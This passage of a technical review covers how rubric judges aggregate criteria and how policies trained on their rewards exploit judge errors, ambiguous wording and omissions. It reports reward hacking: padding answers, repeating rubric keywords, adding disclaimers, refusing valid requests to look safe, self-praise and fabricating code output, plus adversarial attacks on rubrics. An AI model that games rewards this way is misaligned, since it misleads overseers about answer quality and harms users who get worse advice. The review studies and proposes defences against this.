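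Pan and colleagues started with the Pareto rule and then required each criterion's weight to be between 0.20 and 0.40. This settles conflicts of three criteria against one, because the three together weigh at least 0.60 and the one weighs at most 0.40. It doesn't settle two against one with the fourth tied, because the two may together weigh only 0.40, and the one can weigh that much too.

| Rule, applied to 30,425 comparisons | Decided | Winner opposite to the participant's choice |
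|---|---|---|
| Strict Pareto | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Each weight from 0.20 to 0.40 | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| Looser limits, with safety allowed up to 0.55 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Equal weights | 87.8% | 1.9% |

The totals don't show how often the added decisions contradict participants. The 0.20–0.40 rule contradicted participants in 3.9% of the three-against-one cases it added. Equal weights also decide the two-against-one cases, where the published counts imply a contradiction rate of about 13%.

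The third row shows how an author can protect one criterion without letting it decide every comparison. Safety can weigh 0.55, which would leave only 0.45 for the other three criteria combined, so the rule gives no verdict when safety favours one chatbot and the other three criteria favour the other. It still gives a verdict when the only criterion that disagrees with the rest is not safety.

The Pareto rule probably decides so many comparisons partly because participants often judged a criterion to be a tie. Petrova and colleagues report ties in 65% of judgments on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% for the overall winner. A rubric with more criteria or fewer ties would leave more conflicts between criteria. The participants supplied both the criterion scores and the overall choice, as in MultiPref, so error rates would probably be higher if an LLM judge supplied the criterion scores.

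### Choosing a rule

Suppose the ibuprofen rubric has three clear criteria, and a third answer joins the short and detailed ones: "Take paracetamol instead."

| Answer | Warns of kidney damage | Suggests another painkiller | At most 30 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | Met | Not met | Met |
| Detailed answer | Met | Met | Not met |
| "Take paracetamol instead" | Not met | Met | Met |

Each answer meets two criteria, and every pair conflicts. The author can settle some or all of these conflicts in several ways:

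| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | All three tie |
| Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Detailed 0.8, short 0.7, paracetamol 0.5 |
| Priority in the order listed | Detailed first, short second, paracetamol third |
| Veto for omitting the kidney warning | Paracetamol is out, the other two remain undecided |
| Strict Pareto | No winner in any pair |

#### Weights

Weights always produce a score, but the rubric's author has to justify them. Equal weights are also a choice, and they let minor criteria together outweigh an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that names the wrong capital of France but outscores the right answer because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

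Across six benchmarks, asking a model to assign the weights directly changed how often the rubric picked the preferred response by less than one percentage point in either direction. Yang and colleagues instead asked the model which criterion in each pair mattered more and computed weights from the answers. This beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 points, although they chose the method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated the gain. A rubric with 20 criteria needs 380 of these queries per prompt, because the model sees each pair in both orders.

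The weights should go into a calculation outside the judge. When Cao and colleagues gave four judges a six-criterion rubric and asked for an overall verdict, agreement with reference labels rose by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Fitting weights to the judges' separate verdicts on each criterion raised agreement by 2.5 to 4.8 points. Fitting weights requires labelled comparisons, and in a related test the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels per dataset.

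One set of weights may not suit every prompt. The instructions in *Pragma-VL* (2026) offer the judge five weightings, ranging from helpfulness alone, for harmless questions, to harmlessness alone. This makes the trade-off explicit, but the judge must decide what counts as a "grey area", which is also ambiguous.

Two checks take almost no effort. The first is to recompute the ranking with other plausible weights. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), the same four models led under every combined score tested, but the order of the top three depended on the weights. Aich and colleagues recommend the second check, which is to calculate how much of the score a response keeps if it fails the core requirement and meets everything else. If the kidney warning has a weight of 0.5 and the other two criteria have weights of 0.3 and 0.2, an answer that omits the warning can still score 0.5.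 In training, a policy can exploit this by meeting only the easier criteria.

#### Priorities

A strict priority order compares responses on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break a tie. The rubric's author has to rank the criteria but doesn't have to assign them weights. A response that loses on the first criterion can't make up for it on the others, however well it does on them. Ties are common with yes-or-no criteria, so the lower criteria still matter, but on a ten-point scale a one-point difference on the first criterion could decide almost every comparison.

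*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a less strict rule in which additional criteria count only after a response satisfies the essential ones. The reward is zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two, and otherwise it is the usual weighted sum.

#### Vetoes

A veto suits a failure that makes the rest of the response worthless. In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, failing any mandatory criterion reduces the score to zero. A response that passes them all starts at 0.40 and can earn the remaining 0.60 from other criteria. *KWBench* justifies this on the grounds that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well it reads.

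Vetoes magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails each of four mandatory criteria 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 19% of faultless responses will score zero. Ambiguous criteria are even less suited to vetoes. If failing "safe" meant a score of zero, the short answer could receive full marks or nothing, depending on whether the judge takes "safe" to require a referral to a professional.

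Vetoes can also hide differences between weak models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, reserves a score of zero for violations such as tampering with a project's existing tests. A run that misses another essential property can still score up to a cap, such as 0.60. Four of the models it tested earned full credit on 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, so all-or-nothing scoring would have made them look almost the same.

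#### No winner

Letting a judge return no winner avoids inventing a premise, but someone has to deal with the undecided cases. Under the Pareto rule, 22% of the HUMAINE comparisons would be undecided. A judge may also return no winner when it could have told the responses apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), scoring responses separately produced ties on 59.8% of a set of pairs, and comparing them directly reduced ties to 3.9%. The measure of how well the judge chose between two responses rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. The rubric's author should therefore provide separate labels for "equal", "the criteria conflict" and "cannot tell", because a single "tie" label would hide why the judge chose no winner.

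Whether to force a decision depends on how bad a wrong one would be. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong choice and *c* to an abstention, so naming a winner is worthwhile if the chance of error is below *c*. If sending a case to a person carries a tenth of the penalty for a wrong verdict, a developer with HUMAINE's error rates should use the rule for three-against-one conflicts (3.9% error) and send two-against-one conflicts (about 13%) to a person.

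## How policies exploit unclear criteria in training

Training uses the judge's verdicts directly as reward, so if the judge accepts an easily satisfied interpretation of an unclear criterion, the policy can learn to write responses that fit that interpretation. When a judge is used only for evaluation, a person can review pairs of responses it can't decide between.

### How a verdict changes the policy

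Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to one prompt, the judge scores each of them, and the algorithm gives answer *i* an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, so the advantage depends only on differences between rewards within the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

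Suppose a rubric for the ibuprofen question has two criteria of equal weight: "says ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" and "is complete". This time the author uses "complete" to mean that the answer also names a safer alternative. The policy writes four answers:

- A warns about blood pressure and suggests paracetamol.
- B warns about blood pressure and stops there.
- C is a long page about ibuprofen's history, brands, doses and storage. It mentions neither blood pressure nor an alternative.
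- D is one line: "Ask your pharmacist."

| Answer | Intended reward | Advantage | Reward if "complete" means "covers many topics" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.51 | 0.5 | +0.58 |
| B | 0.5 | +0.30 | 0.5 | +0.58 |
| C | 0 | −0.90 | 0.5 | +0.58 |
| D | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −1.73 |

Training makes the long page less likely under the intended reading, but under the other reading it raises the page's probability by as much as the best answer's. The policy can then earn full marks by adding a sentence about blood pressure to the long page, without naming an alternative.

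Some programs, including *MetaRubric*, divide by the sample standard deviation, which gives C advantages of −0.78 and +0.50, so the sign still changes. *MetaRubric* reports the same effect in groups recorded during real training, where removing one undeserved credit could reverse the sign of a response's advantage.

### Random errors and one-sided leniency

A judge that makes random mistakes does less harm than one that always credits long answers, which rewards the policy for length instead of completeness. Suppose a judge applies "complete" as intended but returns the wrong verdict on a random 20% of answers. The average rewards for the four answers are then 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The order is still right, but the differences are smaller, so the policy should still learn to write complete answers, but more slowly.

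Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic problems, where a program knows the right answer. They trained two small models and planted a different fault in the checking program each time:

| Planted fault | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips verdicts at random, at rates of 20% or 50% | Slower progress, similar final level |
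| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Wrongly rejecting good answers did little lasting harm because the policy could learn to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. Wrongly accepting bad answers did more harm, and how much depended on the behaviour that came with whatever triggered the acceptance. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic, while models rewarded for "python" wrote code and then made up its output.

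The checker's initial error rate predicted final accuracy poorly. A checker that accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, allowed half as many wrong answers as one that accepted both, yet it led to lower final accuracy.

These experiments had no rubrics, but the distinction probably applies to rubric-based rewards too. A policy that learns to cover many topics can still name an alternative painkiller. If the judge scores "safe" as "sends the user to a professional", the policy may learn to refer users instead of answering them, which conflicts with being helpful.

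*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of studies on faulty checking programs and judges, finds broadly the same pattern. But it adds that random errors also lower the final level when the training budget is fixed and a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

### Text, judge or omission

A bad response can earn credit because the criterion is ambiguous, because the judge applied a clear criterion wrongly, or because the rubric omits something important. In an example from *MetaRubric*, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives, but the judge passes a response that mentions only that guidelines differ between regions.

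| What the policy exploits | Would a careful grader give credit? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous text | Yes, on a reasonable reading that the author did not intend | The criterion is "considers the patient's location", and the response says guidelines vary by region |
| Judge error | No | The criterion is "asks for the patient's location", and the response is the same |
| Omission | Yes, and the author would agree | The response asks for the location but invents a schedule, and no criterion covers accuracy |

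Shan and Shao attribute linguistic reward hacking mainly to ambiguity and underspecification. They describe three forms: padding an answer to look complete, refusing valid requests to look safe, and repeating the rubric's keywords, as in "I have ensured safety". They present this account as their own synthesis of the literature, not an established finding. Training experiments give much better evidence about judge error and omissions than about ambiguity.

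### False credit under a weak judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a policy's reward comes from credit that better judges would refuse. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was

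$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A response earns the weight of every desirable criterion it meets and every undesirable one it avoids, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. All the weights in their training rubrics were positive, which makes this the same weighted share that Gunjal and colleagues used.

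In each subject, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Everything else was the same. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics and instructions, but was not used in training.

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge with the panel's majority verdict on responses from the untrained policy:

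| Judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The last two columns are labeled false-positive and false-negative rates, but each row adds up to about 100%, so the figures are shares of all verdicts. The chance that a judge credits a criterion the panel rejects is higher than the listed false-positive figure. If the panel rejects about 70% of criteria, which roughly fits its scores for the untrained policy, that chance is about 15% for GPT-4o-mini in medicine (10.3/70) and 28% in science. On the same assumption, nearly a third of the credits that GPT-4o-mini awards in medicine are false, so a judge's rewards can be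 unreliable even when most of its verdicts are correct.

#### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the current policy answer 300 test prompts. They looked for new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

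$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

*N* is 1 if the judge newly credits a criterion, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects that credit. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of those credits, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
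| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credits were false. The same happened in medicine with larger policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. Their share of new credits that were false started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

A rising rate may mean that the policy is collecting more false credits each time, but the rate also rises when genuine gains run out. Other measures show that genuine progress did stop. While the weak judge's reward kept climbing, the panel's reward for the same medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On a HealthBench sample graded by GPT-4.1, this policy improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that.

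The panel is also an imperfect reference. On a separate set of responses graded by experts, its members had a macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.81. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well (0.80), and GPT-4o-mini scored slightly lower (0.75 to 0.76). If the panel is stricter than people would be, the exploitation rates are too high.

The growth of the gap between the two rewards is more reliable than its size at any one time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tests randomly removing criteria during training, points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant and can't make two curves move apart. But Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

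#### Three kinds of false credit

They collected all 53,447 false credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and described in a sentence why the training judge had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions. The examples in this table adapt the categories to the ibuprofen question:

| Kind of false credit | Share | Criterion | Response that wrongly passes |
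|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion is enough | 36.0% | Warns of higher blood pressure and kidney damage | Warns only of higher blood pressure |
| Implied content counts as stated | 34.6% | Says that ibuprofen can weaken the tablets | Says only "don't take them together" |
| Loosely related content counts | 29.4% | Says that ibuprofen can damage the kidneys | Says that ibuprofen has side effects |

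The most common fault, at 32.9% of all cases, was giving credit when a response met only one half of a two-part requirement. The second most common, at 21.1%, was giving credit when a response matched only the general topic. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of faults was almost the same for both and changed little during training.

The first kind is clearly judge error, because the grading instructions told every judge to credit a criterion only if the response met all its parts. The one exception was lists introduced by phrases such as "for example", where one item was enough.

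The second kind is harder to assign because the instructions did not specify whether an implied statement counts. Two careful graders could therefore disagree about "don't take them together". *DRBench Pro* requires a statement or a clear paraphrase, and a similar rule would remove that doubt.

The prompt asked GPT-5.4 why the judge "was fooled" and which requirement it had failed to enforce, so the method attributed every case to the judge's error and could not have identified ambiguous wording as the cause. The exploitation rate also misses cases where the panel accepts the same unintended reading as the training judge, because the credit then counts as genuine progress. This could easily happen, since models tended to share a reading on the Thai bar exam.

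#### A warning sign that needs no judge

Using three frontier models to grade every response is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each test prompt. They then calculated the average log-probability per token that the policy assigned to each answer, once with the rubric in its instructions ($\ell^{\text{rubric}}$) and once with only the user's prompt ($\ell^{\text{prompt}}$). The self-internalization gap is the average difference:

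$$\Delta=\text{mean}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}}-\ell^{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

The gap is normally negative because the policy is more likely to write these answers when it has the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write similar answers without the rubric. These answers are a good target. In medicine, for the policy trained with the weak judge, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38.

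Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the final step in every run, so it did not show that the policies trained with weak judges had stopped improving. The gap can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it does not identify the criterion the policy is exploiting.

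### Credit for missing content

The kinds of false credit that Mahmoud and colleagues found suggest that judges often pass a response without finding the required content in it. *MetaRubric* tested this directly by deleting the content. It took 1,000 responses from training that the judge had credited, and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything that satisfied the criterion and kept the generic statements. The other removed the generic statements and kept the required content. The judge then graded the edited versions:

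| Judge | Credit kept after deleting the required content | Credit kept after deleting generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The required content changed the credit kept by only 11 points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini. A judge that relied on that content would keep almost no credit in the first column and almost all of it in the second.

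Some of the original responses may never have met the criterion, in which case the editor had nothing to remove and the judge repeated its original mistake. Those cases would still be false credit, but counting them would overstate how often the judge misses the deletion of real content.

*MetaRubric* calls this vacuous credit. Under GRPO, if omitting a fact earns as much as including it, the two responses get the same advantage on that criterion, so the criterion doesn't favor the useful one. In the paper's experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on HealthBench with each of these judges, and the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. The panel also used a different grading prompt, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference.

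### Changing the judge while the rubric stays the same

If policies exploit whatever their judge accepts, the same rubric should produce different policies under different judges. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges with the medical and science rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating. The untrained policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 25.7% on HealthBench, and the trained versions scored between 29.6% and 33.9% depending on the judge. The 4.3-point difference between the best and worst judges was about as large as the 3.9-point gain from training with the worst judge.

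Training with most of the judges also made the policy's responses much longer. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the untrained policy's responses averaged 1,610 characters. Training raised this average to 3,016 with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the judge and to 4,742 with GPT-OSS-120B.

The GPT-OSS-120B policy scored 20.8% on this sample, below the untrained model's 26.6%. But the test cut responses off at about 1,000 tokens, and 97% of this policy's responses reached that limit. When Liu and colleagues allowed about 8,000 tokens, no trained policy scored below 29.6%, so unfinished answers probably caused much of the apparent drop.

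Mahmoud and colleagues used the same model as their strong judge. A model that judges single criteria accurately may still favour length when it gives one overall rating, although the two studies also trained different policies on different rubrics.

#### Planting a known preference

Real judges differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which of their habits a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding one known preference to the reward:

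$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

$J_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary rubric score, and *b* is 1 if a second judge detects a particular feature in the response. The four features tested were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself, and a rigid format. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B with one feature at a time on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks.

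The policy exploited the preference in six of the eight settings, where the biased reward kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the rigid format on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy hardly ever produced them by chance.

In the table, onset is the step by which a gap had appeared between the biased and clean rewards and high-scoring responses frequently used the feature. The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and is above 1 if successful responses were more likely than unsuccessful ones to contain the feature. The last column gives the final score on HealthBench itself or, for VerInstruct, on a separate instruction-following test.

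| Training data | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
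| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

On both datasets, exploitation began earlier when the feature tended to appear in good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training then makes the feature more common, so the policy encounters the bonus sooner. Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage, and on HealthBench it left the policy worse than before training (42.8). A short trial run might therefore miss the most harmful shortcut.

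The result gives a reason to worry about ambiguity, although there were only six cases and a bonus for blessings is cruder than a real criterion. The easier reading of a criterion usually overlaps with the intended one. Answers that cover many topics are probably more likely than short ones to name an alternative painkiller, so a policy rewarded for "complete" answers could learn the easier reading early in training.

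### Exploiting what the rubric leaves out

A better judge greatly reduces false credit, but it can't add a criterion missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained model on 500 prompts. A panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when comparing the responses without a rubric.

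Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, and those that require it to avoid errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the first group to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met of the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by training with a more balanced rubric.

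The comparison without a rubric was not neutral either, because the judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long response with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it puts a policy that writes long responses at a disadvantage.

The conflict was also milder on HealthBench prompts, where criteria about what to avoid carry 22.5% of the weight. On the 718 prompts where grading with the rubric and grading without it each produced a majority winner, the trained policy won 68% with the rubric, and the untrained policy won 57% without it.

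*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split with a single judge. Scores rose on criteria about coverage but fell on physicians' criteria that were not used in training. The paper proposes a remedy called ProRubric.

#### Disclaimers

Policies can earn credit especially easily by adding disclaimers. One criterion in the medical rubrics is whether the response "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action". Criteria of this type carried 8.4% of the weight. During training, the share of these criteria that responses met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any category, while the safety rating given without the rubric fell slightly.

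One standard sentence at the end of a response satisfies such a criterion, whatever the rest of the response recommends. The wording is clear, and a judge is right to give credit. The rubric lacks a criterion that checks whether the advice itself is safe.

Ambiguous wording would increase the reward for the sentence even further. If the ibuprofen rubric requires only that a response "is safe", and the judge interprets this as referring the user to a professional, "ask your pharmacist first" gets full credit for safety. The long page about ibuprofen's history could end with that sentence and pass.

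### No clean test of wording

To measure how much ambiguity itself contributes, a researcher would train two policies that differ only in how the rubric words a requirement. One rubric might use "is complete" and the other "names a safer alternative", with the same prompts, judge and weights. People who know the intended meaning would then grade both policies. A literature search found no such experiment. The studies above vary other things:

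| Study | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | The checking program's errors | The arithmetic task, with no rubric |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak and strong judge | The training judge | The rubric |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judge only | Whether the evaluating judges use the rubric | The policies |
| Liu and colleagues | The training judge | The rubric |
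| Wang and colleagues | A planted bonus | The rubric and the clean judge |
| *MetaRubric*, deletion test | The response | The criterion and the judge |

The closest evidence comes from another experiment in *MetaRubric*. The paper's full method rewrites unclear criteria during training, adjusts their weights, and checks that a response contains what it gets credit for. Freezing both the wording and the weights lowered a 4-billion-parameter policy's accuracy score on the hard subset of HealthBench by 3.17 points. Freezing the wording hurt more than freezing the weights. This suggests that clearer text helped, but the score measures response quality, not how much false credit the policy received.

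However, retraining the same model from the start with the final, clarified rubric raised its score only from 8.83 to 9.04, compared with 13.02 for the full method. Ordinary GRPO with the original rubric reached 10.56. Clearer wording alone did not produce the full method's gain, although each figure comes from one run and the runs may differ in more than the rubric. *MetaRubric* suggests that the revisions helped because they matched the mistakes the policy was making at the time.

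## Limiting exploitation before and during training

Retraining with *MetaRubric*'s final, clearer rubric gained little, so a team can't count on wording alone to stop a policy from exploiting its reward. The team can also test the rubric adversarially before training, choose an aggregation method that rewards shortcuts less, and keep checking the policy's responses during training.

### Attacking the rubric before training

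Agreement studies use ordinary responses, which nobody wrote to fool the judge, but a policy may learn to fool it during training. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, therefore add an attack to the usual checks. Their audit is for rubrics that developers reuse across many prompts, and it has four parts:

- **Structure.** Three models check whether each criterion measures a single behaviour, avoids contradicting itself, gives concrete conditions for high and low scores, and makes clear when it applies. They also check that a judge could grade it from the conversation and any supplied context.
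- **Reliability.** The audit measures how far different judges agree, how often one judge changes its verdict, and how much scores move when someone paraphrases the rubric.
- **Preference fit.** One test is how well a judge with the rubric predicts which of two responses people preferred.
- **Robustness.** A model tries to earn high scores while violating the intent of each criterion.

In the robustness test, the judge scores each attack from 0 to 10. A verifier model, which sees neither the score nor the attack strategy, then decides whether the response meets the criterion. The verified fool rate is the share of attacks that score at least 7 and that the verifier labels as exploits.

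Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from six programs. One of them, AgentEval, derives criteria from a description of the task, and the other five use people's preferences between responses.

| Program that wrote the rubric | Krippendorff's alpha between judges | Verified fool rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50% |
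| CritiQ | 0.36 | 44% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% |

Judges agreed most on AgentEval's criteria and least on Auto-Rubric's, yet these two rubrics were the hardest to exploit. Inverse CAI came close to AgentEval on agreement, but more than half of the attacks on it succeeded, so high agreement does not guarantee that a rubric is hard to exploit. Auto-Rubric's low rate of successful attacks may not be a strength, because only 3% of its criteria applied to a typical prompt on the dataset where Roy and colleagues measured this rate.

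Specific wording did not prevent attacks. Roy and colleagues think the detail in PReMISE's own criteria gave the attacker a precise target.

A model repairs a criterion by using the cases the judge got wrong to propose an edit from a fixed list. The edit can state when the criterion applies, cap the score, replace an abstract term with something observable, or add a clause about what not to reward. For "complete" in the ibuprofen rubric, that clause might be "Do not give credit for topics the user did not ask about", which would deny credit to the long page on the drug's history. The program accepts an edit only if it lowers the fool rate on separate development cases and keeps agreement within a set limit.

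When the repairs were not allowed to reduce agreement on the development cases, they cut the overall fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, and alpha fell from 0.531 to 0.519. Without that limit, the fool rate fell to 29.9% and alpha to 0.488.

The repaired rubrics did not predict people's preferences any better, with accuracy staying at about 65%. People confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits the verifier flagged. Roy and colleagues did not use the rubrics as training rewards, so it is unknown whether a lower fool rate reduces reward hacking.

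#### Repairing a rubric for one prompt

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, apply a similar idea to rubrics written for a single prompt, and they do train policies with the result. Their program repeats five steps:

1. An attacker model writes a complete answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and names the defect.
2. The judge grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer passes everything.
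3. A second judge, which sees neither the criteria nor the verdicts, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect.
5. The program keeps the change if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model finds that the other criteria are still sound.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. In one example of an omission, the rubric checked only that the answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia received full marks. In a different example, the rubric asked for a definition of convergence without specifying what a correct definition contains, and a wrong one passed. The repair added the correct definition to the criterion.

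Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired responses. Rubrics drafted from the prompt alone identified the better response 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer; on one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose from 4.4 to 4.7.

Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing out a bad answer, perhaps because some of the defects were imaginary and the repairs penalised good answers. An author who attacks a rubric by hand should also write the bad answer in full and have the judge grade it.

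Three small policies trained with the repaired rubrics scored best on 13 of 15 measures, but never beat the next best method by more than 1.6 points. They led on every measure that adjusts for length or formatting, so longer answers probably don't explain the gains. However, Yang and colleagues did not measure false credit during training. Repairing each rubric takes several rounds of model calls, but a team only has to do it once.

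### Choosing how the verdicts add up

When the reward is a weighted sum of criterion scores, a policy can make up for missing a vital criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures the damage this can do. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored the policy on two parts of HealthBench. "Coverage" is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. "Appropriateness" is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training.

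Ordinary training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One criterion required the response not to bury its advice to seek care in other text.

The researchers had predicted the problem by editing 300 answers from the untrained model and grading them again:

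| Edit | Change in reward, weighted sum | Change in reward, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing an answer changed each reward by about one point, so the weighted sum barely changed when an answer included a needless test or left out a recommendation. A team can run the same check on its own rubric before training.

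#### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric, the paper's remedy, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. In medical triage, these are ruling out emergencies, deciding on tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the response complies with every criterion in it:

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

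Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group *k*, $\tilde w_k$ is the sum of the absolute values of their weights, and $q_i$ is 1 if the response complies with criterion *i* and 0 if not. Suppose one group requires a kidney warning, an alternative painkiller and advice to take ibuprofen with food, all with equal weight. A response that omits only the kidney warning earns two-thirds of the group's weight if the criteria are summed, but nothing under ProRubric.

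Each group also has a failure clause, which removes the group's credit if the response does something specific, such as delaying urgent care. A model writes the groups and clauses once, before training, and the judge then returns one verdict per group.

The table shows averages over three training runs:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
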